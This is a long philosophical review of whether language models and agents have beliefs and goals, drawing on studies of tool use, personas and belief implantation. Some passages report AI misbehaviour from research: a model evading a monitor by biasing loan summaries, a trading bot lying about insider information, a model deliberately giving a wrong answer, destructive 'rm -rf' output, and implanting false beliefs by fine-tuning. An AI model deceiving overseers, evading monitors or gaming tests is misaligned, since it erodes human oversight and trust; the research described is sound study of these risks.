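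The argument depends mostly on its opening observation. A sceptic would say that ChatGPT produces text that people can use as an answer, and that whether it has answered anything is the point in dispute. Cappelen and Dever reply that hundreds of millions of people, over billions of exchanges, have taken ChatGPT to understand them while knowing that it is not a living thing. Cappelen and Dever trust this evidence more than any theory of how words get their meaning.

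But a large number of judgements adds little evidence if people are making the same mistake for the same reason. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, though it agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views contain such assumptions too. Heyes and Dickinson had a similar worry about animals.

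Cappelen and Dever also offer a rough model, "Saying-to-Believing", of how ChatGPT might form beliefs. On this model, ChatGPT believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia because its training inclined it to say so. The inclination doesn't need to come from an earlier belief. They compare this to a speaker's feel for grammar. People can usually tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks, and this feeling is evidence because long exposure to the language produced it.

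The comparison makes it plausible that an inclination to say something can be a guide to the truth, but it is less convincing as an account of belief. If a user asks a model to write a speech for someone who thinks the earth is flat, the model will be inclined to produce many sentences that it would contradict if asked directly. To say which of these it believes, we need to distinguish believing something from being inclined to say it, and with people we often do this by looking at how they act.

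### Whether a model's text is stable enough to show a goal

Goldstein and Levinstein instead take existing theories of belief and ask whether language models meet the conditions those theories set. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes over what these models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so it is not surprising that even the starting point is controversial.

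Goldstein and Levinstein agree with Cappelen and Dever that producing text can be action. They ask us to imagine a human who does everything by writing, and see no reason why this person could not have beliefs and desires. Much modern work consists of producing text, and different texts can have very different results.

Their evidence that a model can use text to pursue a goal comes partly from games. Mei and colleagues (2024) studied how ChatGPT played the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, offers a way to divide some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers as proposer after it had played as responder. The GPT-4 version did not change its offers, but it tended to ask for less as responder after it had played as proposer.

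Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to use game theory in dealing with others. They may be right, but the results fit several explanations. A model might offer more because it aims at a fair division, or because it expects the other player to reject a low offer. The earlier round might also have made generous offers more likely even if the model had no goal in the game. An experimenter could begin to separate these possibilities by changing the payoffs and telling the model what the other player will accept.

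A bigger problem is that small changes in how a request is worded can make a model behave very differently. If someone recommended one investment when asked politely and the opposite one when asked bluntly, we would struggle to say what they were trying to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, and they consider two replies.

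One possibility is that each conversation involves a different agent. An instance playing chess has the goal of winning and no goal involving poetry, while another instance of the same model has the goal of writing a good poem. This fits the earlier suggestion that an instance is a better candidate for having beliefs than the trained model. But treating instances as separate agents only helps if behaviour within each conversation is stable. If an instance abandoned a winning plan because its opponent had started writing in capitals, calling it a separate agent would not make sense of its moves.

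The other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs. The model might then tell two users opposite things while believing only one of them. This requires that a model can say something it doesn't believe, which Saying-to-Believing does not easily allow. The reply also needs independent support, because almost anything a chatbot writes could please someone. The goal explains little unless it predicts which answer a particular user will get.

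Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is an open question whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. They suggest putting models in the same game under many different prompts to see whether their strategies stay the same. This seems the right kind of test for the premise that a text-only model does not act. Asserting and advising are actions, but a string of words counts as an assertion or as advice only if it is part of a reasonably steady pattern of pursuing a goal.

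### The octopus and the world behind the words

A sceptic might object that even a perfectly steady model would be manipulating words without any idea of what they are about. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this objection with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day an islander invents a catapult and describes it.

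Bender and Koller think the octopus has learned which words go with which but nothing about what they stand for, so if someone showed it several objects, it could not pick out the one a word referred to. They think the same is true of a language model trained only on text.

Cappelen and Dever reply that this test is far too strict. People can talk about Plato without being able to recognise him, and about the Tianzi mountains in China without having been there. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that someone who is quite wrong about who the logician Kurt Gödel was can still refer to him by name. On such views, a word gets its reference partly from a chain of earlier uses that leads back to the person or thing. Language models are trained on text full of words with such histories, so Cappelen and Dever think that a model's use of "Paris" can be about Paris too.

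This is a strong reply to the claim that a speaker must be able to pick out what their words refer to, but it does not show that a system has beliefs. An audiobook also contains the name "Paris", with the same history, and nobody thinks the recording believes anything about the city. To have beliefs about Paris, a system needs some internal state that reflects how things are there and that it can use.

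Goldstein and Levinstein come closer to supplying this. They have no firm view about the octopus, but they point out that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what caused the text it receives, as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. If islanders regularly report wet clothes after dark clouds, the octopus could suppose that something falling from the clouds makes things wet, even if it has never been above the surface. The words would then be evidence about the islands.

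Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained standard language models on sequences generated by a hidden process. The models' activations came to reflect the structure of that process, in the arrangement that theory predicted for an ideal observer keeping track of it. The models had received only the sequences, so they had learned something about the source from its output.

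Goldstein and Levinstein also describe evidence that models can go beyond what they have memorised. Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. At first the model answered every training problem correctly but did badly on new ones. After much more training, it developed a general method that worked on new problems too, and then discarded what it had memorised. Li and colleagues' Othello model is another example. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers left every game that began with one of them out of the training data, the model still played just as well in games with that opening.

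Other results are less encouraging. Some researchers think that the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, which is strange if they have learned a fact about A and B. Still, Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, and the octopus story gives little reason to doubt it. An octopus that had overheard only small talk might well be baffled by a catapult, but a model's training text includes physics textbooks and descriptions of actual catapults.

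### Whether the world can prove a model wrong

If the octopus tells the islander to use a longer rope and the advice is bad, the islander can try the catapult and see the coconut fall short. The octopus will learn this only if the islander mentions it. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London thinks this sort of difference matters for belief. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), he argues that something has beliefs about our shared world, in the fullest sense, only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world.

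Shanahan imagines asking a human, Bob, and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. If challenged, Bob can check by looking at a map or asking someone who knows the region, but the chatbot can do neither. Shanahan thinks that saying the chatbot "knows" the answer is a convenient way of speaking, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that his argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that he was not denying that language models could ever have beliefs, as some readers thought. The word's original use is in situations where someone finds something out and adjusts what they say and do. For instance, a person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and report back. A simple chatbot cannot, so Shanahan recommends caution in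 applying the word to it.

Cappelen and Dever object that many people fail to update their beliefs appropriately but still have beliefs. They also give an example of ChatGPT updating. A user tells it that they have drawn a marble at random from a bag of 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT puts the probability that the marble is red at 99.9%. When the user adds that the marble is small, ChatGPT lowers the probability to zero. Cappelen and Dever see no important difference between learning about marbles from what someone writes and learning about them through the eyes, since in both cases something stands between the marbles and the believer.

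The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. A system with fixed parameters might be unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn within a conversation, because its activations depend on all the text so far. They suggest that what a model has stored in its parameters may fail Helton's test even though the representations it forms during a conversation pass.

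The marble example answers the objection that a text-only model cannot respond to evidence at all. It does not show that the model can discover that the user is lying about the marbles, and a person who could look in the bag would be better placed to find out. But this is a difference of degree, because a chatbot can ask the user to check the colour again, as a person who was not in the room would have to do.

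The weather watchers complicate Shanahan's position too. A weather watcher that expects rain can see the sky clear and learn that it was wrong, even though it cannot act. The paralysed woman likewise finds out that her brother is late. Neither can go and look, so Shanahan's requirement seems to combine two abilities, taking in evidence and going out to get it. The imaginary cases suggest that a believer does not need the second, although it makes beliefs much easier to correct and gives other people far more to observe.

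### What the ability to act would add

Shanahan thinks each new way of engaging with the world makes it less misleading to speak of belief. A system that can retrieve web pages or run code is closer than a simple chatbot to the cases the word was first used for, and a system that controls a robot can be closer still. Shanahan is cautious even about robots. In the SayCan system, a language model suggests steps such as finding a sponge, while a separate component estimates from the robot's sensor data which steps are possible. The robot moves around a real room, but its language model learned from text alone, and the system uses language for very little. By comparison, a coding agent that opens a file to check for a fault does something quite like looking into the pot, though its surroundings are files.

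Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT already has beliefs, so on their view, tools give it new ways to act on them. Tools also provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's impression of a conversation. Someone who doubts that a model has really told them where a fault is can watch the model try to fix it.

The change matters most on an interpretationist view. A model that produces scattered and unstable text may have no beliefs, because no set of beliefs and desires makes good sense of what it does. If the same model later carries out a long plan and revises it when a test fails, such a set may exist. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence from coding agents striking but list several reasons for doubt. Users set these agents' goals, and each session typically starts without memory of the last. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow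 tendencies that shift with the prompt. An agent's apparent goals might then be a patchwork from its training and instructions.

For a representationalist, giving a model tools need not create any beliefs. If a state already had the right content and played the right part in the model's reasoning, it was a belief before the model had tools. Tools would let researchers see whether the state also affects what the model does when the result matters to its task. Strawson could say much the same about a weather watcher that became able to act.

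The sceptic who argues from the two premises could no longer use that argument against a system that acts, but would not have to accept that the system has beliefs. Ants act when they remove their dead, but they do so as a fixed response. If a few words in the context triggered a tool call in an equally fixed way, the call would be no better evidence of belief.

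## What counts as an action, whose it is and what it aims at

On a Unix computer, the command "rm -rf" deletes a folder's contents without asking for confirmation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dunefsky and Cohan trained a language model to answer a coding question with this command. In a chat window, such an answer is only text, and nothing happens unless someone runs it. If a model outputs the same command in a tool call, the harness runs it and the files are deleted.

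A model produces likely tokens whether it is calling a tool or answering in chat. If the tool call is an action and the chat answer is not, the difference must lie in what surrounds the text. The tool call has a lasting effect, it brings back feedback that the agent does not control, and it may have bad consequences if the agent is wrong. Four cases help to test whether any of these features makes the difference: a model picks option B in a multiple-choice test, says it would bet $100 on rain tomorrow, moves its character through a door in a simulated world, or deletes a file.

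### What separates an action from an utterance

An action doesn't need a lasting effect to be evidence of belief, and having one isn't enough, though lasting effects seem to sort these cases well. The deleted file stays deleted and the character stays in the next room, while the test answer and the imaginary bet change only the transcript. But some very good evidence of belief comes from actions that have no effect. When Adams and Dickinson tested their rats, pressing the lever delivered nothing, and the evidence was how often the rats pressed it anyway. A fixed reflex could also delete a file, and that wouldn't be evidence of belief.

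Feedback is a better criterion for action. When a model writes with nothing else responding, it also writes what follows its answer, so it can continue as though the answer had been right. In a simulated world, separate software works out the result, and a model that tries to walk through a wall receives the result that it has not moved. If a model deletes a file, a program that needed the file may stop working. By contrast, a multiple-choice test usually ends with the answer, and a model that predicts rain for the next day is not told whether it rained. The rats had no feedback from the lever during their test, but they had learned earlier what pressing it did. So feedback need not follow every action, as long as the agent has had some way of finding out what its actions do.

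The requirement that the agent lose something by being wrong is harder to apply, because we cannot say what counts as a loss to a system until we know what it wants. Deleting the wrong file is a loss to the programmer, but it is a loss to the agent only if the agent had a goal that the file served. The bet specifies a loss, but nobody will collect it. In training, developers may adjust a model's parameters to make a wrong test answer less likely, but it is hard to see this as a loss to the instance that gave the answer.

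Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos AI Research, bases his criterion for agency on the process behind an output. As the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise it, a system is an agent if sensitivity to instrumental value can explain its outputs. This means that the system uses information about its goals to change itself so that its outputs serve those goals better over several steps. An image classifier fails, and so does a machine whose useful behaviour comes entirely from its designer's knowledge. Butlin treats a basic chatbot as borderline and accepts the inhabitants of Smallville as agents. The clearest case is Reflexion, a kind of agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in the next attempt.

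On this approach, an output is an action to the extent that the system produces it because of what it will bring about. Some utterances qualify. As Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing*, we ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the other person may know it. A tool call could be a mere reflex and so fail to qualify, but tool calls are easier to test than utterances. An experimenter can secretly change what a command does, much as Hershberger changed the effect of walking towards the food bowl, and see whether the agent adjusts. This can be done equally well with the deleted file and the move in the simulated world, but not with the test answer or the imaginary bet, which have no results to change.

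### When the action is a final answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) use the word "action" much more broadly. They gave two models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, questions accompanied by misleading claims, such as a claim that the BBC says New York is the capital of France. Each model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer. The researchers counted that answer as the action, and the model's internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs.

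To measure each belief's strength, the researchers took the model's activations at one layer and one step of its reasoning. They inserted these into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the output mentioned Paris, that layer and step scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The belief's "dominance" was its average score over all layers and steps. The difference between the two dominance scores predicted which answer the model would give. By strengthening one of the representations, the researchers could steer the answer towards it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

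This is good evidence that representations inside the model affect its answers, which is part of what Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition requires. It is much weaker evidence that the model believes New York is the capital of France. Representing New York is different from representing a fact about it, and strengthening the representation might only make the model more likely to write the name. A better test would use outputs that do not contain the name. If strengthening the New York representation led the model to advise a traveller to the French capital to bring dollars, that would suggest it had changed its view of where the capital was.

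In some trials, the prompt also told the model to treat the user's claims as absolutely authoritative. A model that then answers "New York" may believe the user's claim, or it may believe that Paris is the capital and be following the instruction. Calling the answer an action does not help decide which, because the experimenter still has to know what the model was trying to do.

### Why animals are easier to read

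Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ran into this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To check a tool that detects when a model is trying to deceive someone, researchers need examples in which they already know that the model was deceiving, and this requires knowing what it believed and wanted.

Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a "triad" in which knowing any two helps us predict or infer the third. With animals, we can usually guess the desire, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain most of what they do. So when a dog approaches unattended food, we can infer something about what it believes. Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models. Developers train a model to reduce its prediction error, but Smith and colleagues compare saying that the model wants this to saying that an animal wants to spread its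 genes, which we don't expect an animal to think about.

A model's beliefs also depend much more on context. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another developer's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They could do it with convincing evidence that it was not Qwen, or with prompts like those people use to get around a model's safeguards. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the original instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself.

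In another prompt, the researchers told Gemini that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that everything was secure, but described its own rigid posture and professional expression, as a novelist might. In tests with prompts of this type, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told it could stop role-playing. So describing a situation to a model may change its beliefs or may only start a performance. An experimenter who moves a rat to a new cage does not have to consider whether the rat is role-playing.

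It is also hard to separate what a model does from what it says in a conversation. Smith and colleagues think the best evidence of an intention to deceive is an action that contradicts what someone claims to believe. If a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two statements and no obvious reason to trust one over the other. But suppose a coding agent reports that it cannot find a file and then edits that file. The edit is better evidence than the report, because it works only if the file is at the path given in the agent's command.

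This is why Smith and colleagues expect agents to give clearer evidence. Another advantage is that an experimenter can put a fact in the agent's environment without stating it in the instructions. An agent that discovers from an error message that a program needs a certain file has less reason to treat the requirement as part of a story.

Smith and colleagues do not think that tools remove the problem. In a scenario several researchers have used, a model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives an illicit tip. If it trades on the tip and then denies to its boss that it had inside information, its action conflicts with its denial, but it may have understood the whole exchange as role-play. In another study, a model was trained to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically,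 which helped it get the reward without alerting the monitor. It might have planned this, but Smith and colleagues think a learned reflex is more likely, given such narrow training.

### One deletion, three explanations

Suppose the agent repairing a login page deletes a file. The table lists three pairs of belief and desire that would explain the deletion, and what each pair predicts the agent will do if the experimenter changes the situation.

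| Belief | Desire | If the agent learns that the program needs the file | If all the tests already pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the file | A tidy project | Leaves it | Deletes it |
| The file is making a test fail | Every test to pass, whatever else breaks | Deletes it | Leaves it |
| The programmer asked for its removal | To follow requests to the letter | Deletes it | Deletes it |

The deletion fits all three pairs equally well, and an observer needs both changes to tell them apart. Even then, someone could invent a fourth pair that makes the same predictions as one of these. Smith and colleagues accept that some of this uncertainty may be permanent. If a man says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in his coat pocket. We can still predict that he will ask someone to let him in.

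They also found a real case with the same structure. A user asked Gemma, another of Google's models, a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help them make a biological weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then added that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that it was trying to refuse while obeying the format instruction. If Gemma had stopped after the letter, the same response could have come from a model that was trying to help but did not know the answer, or from one that knew it and was trying to mislead the user.

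### Whether a goal in the prompt can replace hunger

The obvious remedy is to state a goal in the prompt and let it serve the role that hunger serves for a rat. In *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), which Beckmann and Butlin discuss, Goldstein and Lederman give this idea some support by proposing that instances tend to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that their behaviour also depends on goals in the prompt.

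Critics can say that an instruction is not a desire. *Transforming Agency* (2024) traces the enthusiasm for autonomous agents to how readily language models take commands, and a system can carry out a command without caring about the result. Butlin makes a more specific objection, using the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman. Whenever Radioman is near a radio that is off, he turns it on, although he sees nothing good in doing so and it is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Like a desire, his state combines with his beliefs to produce action, but it doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn on radios.

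Butlin therefore also requires that the system choose actions by a process that can succeed or fail at serving its objectives, and that it acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. The agents in Smallville do not meet the second condition because their designers fixed their goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that these agents use their goals in working out how to achieve larger ones, so the goals are not isolated compulsions like Radioman's.

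This dispute may matter less than it seems to for identifying beliefs. If Radioman crosses the room and turns a knob on a wooden box, we have good reason to think he believes the box is a radio, whether or not he has a proper desire to turn it on. We need a state that reliably combines with his beliefs to produce action. Stalnaker's definition would count any such state as a desire, as would similar action-based theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even hunger might not count as a desire under a stricter test, as Butlin argues in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017).

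A more serious difficulty is that the agent may not be pursuing the goal in the prompt. Animal researchers test what an animal wants instead of relying on hunger alone. Adams and Dickinson, for example, checked that their rats ate fewer pellets after the illness. An experimenter can make similar checks on an agent. If its goal is a working login page, it should try something else when a repair fails, stop when the page works, and reject a change that would make the tests pass but leave users unable to log in. An agent that accepts such a change is probably trying to pass the tests, and we would misread its beliefs if we assumed it was trying to repair the page.

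Researchers have found it harder to identify a model's preferences when they haven't assigned them. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose. The two agreed more closely in some conditions than in others, and only for certain models. In one experiment, responses were generally inconsistent when the researchers changed the set-up. An assigned goal is therefore a better starting point, if the experimenter checks it separately.

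### Who the believer is

An action is evidence about the beliefs of whatever performed it, and it is not obvious what performs a language-model agent's actions. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that we are dealing with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as believing something, whether or not it really believes it.

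According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the trained model as a candidate for the quasi-agent because it is an abstract pattern of parameters, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California might handle successive parts of one conversation, and each might be handling many other conversations too. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* presents Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also depends on hardware around the world. Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a "thread", a conversation held together by its memory even if the company switches models partway through. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this account deals mainly with the mechanics of conversations and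 leaves out phenomenology.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread, because an instance includes more than its transcript. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers that later steps can use. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the new line and helped steer the line towards that ending. If another model took over halfway through, it would have to build its own representations from the words so far and might end the line with "habit". Similarly, a coding agent that changes models during a repair keeps the error message but may lose any plan it had not written down.

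Another candidate is the persona, the character that a model presents. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing one character, or as a mixture of many possible characters. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" more narrowly, for a stable set of dispositions that recurs in different contexts. Dunefsky and Cohan's model shows why such a persona might matter. After its training on the deletion command, it also named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. We can predict both answers by supposing that training made the model adopt a malicious persona, but nothing about computer files would lead us to expect the dinner answer.

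Personas can change during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to claim to be conscious. When they asked it who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then edited the numbers it had stored while writing its earlier replies, without changing the transcript, and it called itself a language model all ten times. The experiment was small and preliminary, but it suggests that these stored numbers help maintain a persona.

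If the persona changes during a repair, the new persona still has access to everything the instance has learned about the fault. This is a reason to attribute beliefs about the agent's surroundings to the instance, even if the persona is a better guide to what the agent wants. The division is not perfect, since Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that a model's internal representation of which claims are true can vary with the persona.

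A briefly adopted role is a poorer candidate for having beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that comparisons with role-play usually assume that some underlying agent is playing the role. Under Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's rule, something has no mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does, which excludes puppets and fictional characters. So if an assistant is playing Darwin and choosing each line to suit the part, any beliefs belong to the assistant.

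The believer could also be the whole system, including the harness, tools and memory files. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* takes this approach, attributing beliefs and desires to agents that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals in readable text. A system might even have goals that its central component lacks. One contributor to the discussion *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* thinks this is common in corporations and sees something similar in language-model agents.

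When information has to last, the whole system is the most natural candidate for the believer. Suppose an agent writes in a project file that the login fault comes from expired sessions, and the next day a new instance reads the note and goes straight to the right code. The new instance had no such belief until it read the note, but the system kept the information overnight and then used it. Within a single session, the instance can usually be treated as the believer. If two instances receive different error messages and open different files, neither has contradicted itself. Experiments on whether models' choices match their stated beliefs may therefore be comparing two believers if they ask one instance what it believes and then watch what another does.

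## Whether agents adjust their actions to changed goals and changed facts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the 50% time horizon to measure the length of tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define this horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR (2026), the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

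Long jobs present unexpected problems, so an agent probably couldn't complete one with a single fixed routine like the ant's removal of its dead, but it might with many small routines. An error message that names a file could prompt the agent to open that file, much as each junction prompts the next turn for a driver who sets out for the shops and ends up at the office out of habit. Developers train agents on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, which gives agents many chances to learn such routines. An agent's success could therefore show only that its routines suit the work, and not that it takes each step because of what it expects the step to achieve.

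Persistence is no better as a sign. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which an agent can measure the height of blocks any number of times. More measurements are supposed to indicate a stronger commitment to the goal.

As its designers acknowledge, the measure can't distinguish deliberate effort from a model stuck repeating the same output, because it counts measurements. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the agent adjusts, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats.

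### A devaluation test for an agent

Suppose a coding agent can prepare pictures for a company's website with either of two commands, A and B. It learns from the output files that A saves pictures in a compact format and B saves them in an older, bulkier one. Pages with compact pictures load faster and earn a higher score, so the agent soon uses A every time. One copy of the agent prepares five pages this way, and another prepares two hundred.

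The agent then sorts customer complaints, a job in which it can use neither command. Several customers complain that their phones cannot display the compact format. Finally, the agent goes back to preparing pictures. Both commands now return only the word "done", so the agent cannot find out whether its pages work. The experimenter records which command the agent uses first.

If the agent uses A out of habit, it will keep using A, and the copy with more practice should be more likely to do so. If it acts on a belief that A produces compact pictures and a desire for pages that customers can see, it will switch to B at once. To do this, it must combine what it learned in practice with what it learned from the complaints, because the complaints don't mention the commands and compact pictures caused no trouble during practice. A control copy reads complaints about a third format, which neither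 command produces. If this copy also switches to B, complaints about pictures make the agent change commands even when its command didn't produce the format complained about.

An agent may keep using A out of ignorance rather than habit. It may never have learned which command produces which format, or it may not have learned that the complaints mattered, like the thirsty rats that had not yet tasted the sucrose again. To check, the experimenter can copy the agent, with all the text in its context, just before the final choice and question the copy about the formats, leaving the original undisturbed. If the copy answers that A produces pictures customers cannot see, and the original uses A anyway, habit becomes a much better explanation.

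Telling the agent to stop using A would be simpler, but it would make the test too easy. Developers train models to follow instructions, so an agent could obey this one with no idea of what A produces. Telling it that compact pictures are now worthless is better, because the agent has to connect them with A itself. But the message still identifies what has lost its value and implies that the agent should do something about it. When the agent comes across the complaints during another job, it has to work out for itself that they are relevant to the pictures.

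No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a language-model agent. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), who are interested in compulsive behaviour in people, propose the closest design in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* but have not carried it out. An experimenter would reward an agent for its responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. The experimenter would then make a reward worthless, either by silently setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback.

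Schulz and Scheuber add a "told copy" of the agent, which reads a description of the training history instead of being trained. If it behaves like the trained agent, a description alone is enough to produce the behaviour, and the model may be extrapolating from what people have written about rewards and habits. This would be a serious problem for anyone using the agent to study a human disorder. It matters less to the question of whether the agent has beliefs, since a person can also learn from a description which button gives which prize, and act on it.

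They also warn that a system can solve a task this simple in many ways, so they would also intervene inside the agent, silencing the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent then stopped working for the worthless reward, that would show that habit had been overriding what it knew. This test requires researchers to separate the agent's habits from its goal-directed processes, which may be difficult in a language model. An agent that stayed flexible after long practice would not be unusual. Schulz and Scheuber cite five attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people through very long training, all of which failed.

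### Indirect evidence about habits and goals

Psychologists also use the two-step task to separate habit from planning. A player chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a particular second stage, where a further choice may win treasure. In *CogBench* (2024), each option leads to its usual stage 70% of the time. Suppose a player's first choice leads to the unlikely stage and the player wins treasure there. A player who repeats whatever came before a reward will make the same first choice again, while one who knows how the stages are connected will switch to the option that usually leads to that stage.

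*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reported that GPT-3 tended to switch in the two-step task. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had already reported the same pattern in a neural network, even though the network's training method only strengthened choices that brought reward. So training an agent by reinforcement learning does not show that it has only habits. But the two-step task, unlike a devaluation test, gives the player feedback after every round. Psychologists had also been using the task since 2011, so GPT-3's training text may have described how people play it.

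An agent can also fail to adjust because it has kept an old goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents managed a simulated share portfolio while their goal switched, for instance between making profits and reducing emissions. When switching was the only pressure on them, agents that drifted from their assigned goal nearly always described a mixture of the old goal and the new one. An observer who assumed that such an agent wanted only profit might take a poor investment as a sign of a false belief about the company.

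People also persist with old goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested models on a game in which people tend to pursue a goal long after a better one has become available. Most models differed from the human average. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but completed fewer goals, possibly because it chose worse alternatives when it abandoned a goal. Since people have beliefs and still persist, such persistence is a poor reason to deny that an agent has beliefs.

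### When a familiar tool stops working

An agent's circumstances can change while its goal stays the same. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a card-sorting test in which the experimenter changes the sorting rule without telling the person being tested. The agents worked on scheduling tasks with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names, but only one group was reliable at a time. The reliable group changed after turn 15 of 90 and, in some branches, again after turns 40 and 65. The agent could learn of a change only from whether its calls succeeded.

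Ye ran four models and measured how often each used exactly the same combination of tool groups throughout the period after a change. Mimo-v2.5 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite did so in 66% of these periods, deepseek-v4-pro in 50% and gpt-5.5 in 9%. Deepseek-v4-pro tended to commit to one group early and stay with it. At turn 41, a group that had never been reliable became the reliable one, and gemini-3.5-flash-lite completed its task on only 39% of the following turns.

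This is a worse failure than the one a devaluation test is designed to detect. A rat that presses a lever from habit during such a test has no new experience to correct it. These agents had feedback from every call, and repeated failure should weaken even a habit.

GPT-5.5 did better, completing 87% of turns after the same change, but it usually called other groups too, and only a quarter of its calls went to the reliable one. This may be a sensible precaution when nobody knows which tool will work and extra calls have little downside, or it may just be a broader routine. Ye then added a prompt telling agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch after a failure. Ye's accuracy score is the share of calls that went to the reliable group, multiplied across the periods after each change. It rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek, but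 hardly changed for MiMo and rose only slightly for Gemini. So GPT-5.5 could keep track of which tools worked, but the result would be better evidence of belief if it had found the strategy itself instead of getting it from the prompt.

### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can also change what the model takes to be true instead of changing the world around the agent. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in a language model, one at a time. Some were plausible news stories, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

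The researchers compared a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the model's parameters, and synthetic document fine-tuning. The last method trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then gave the model practical tasks for which the claim mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven. A second model judged whether the result fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous cases.

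Prompting and fine-tuning both led models to use most of the claims in their work, except the absurd ones, while direct editing mostly failed. The fine-tuned models also applied the claims to distantly related questions. For example, the researchers asked for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. Claims about gravity affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. A model that had merely learned to write "450" near the word "cake" would not do this. The implanted claims seem to bear on many possible outputs, as Sterelny's decoupled representations bear on many possible actions.

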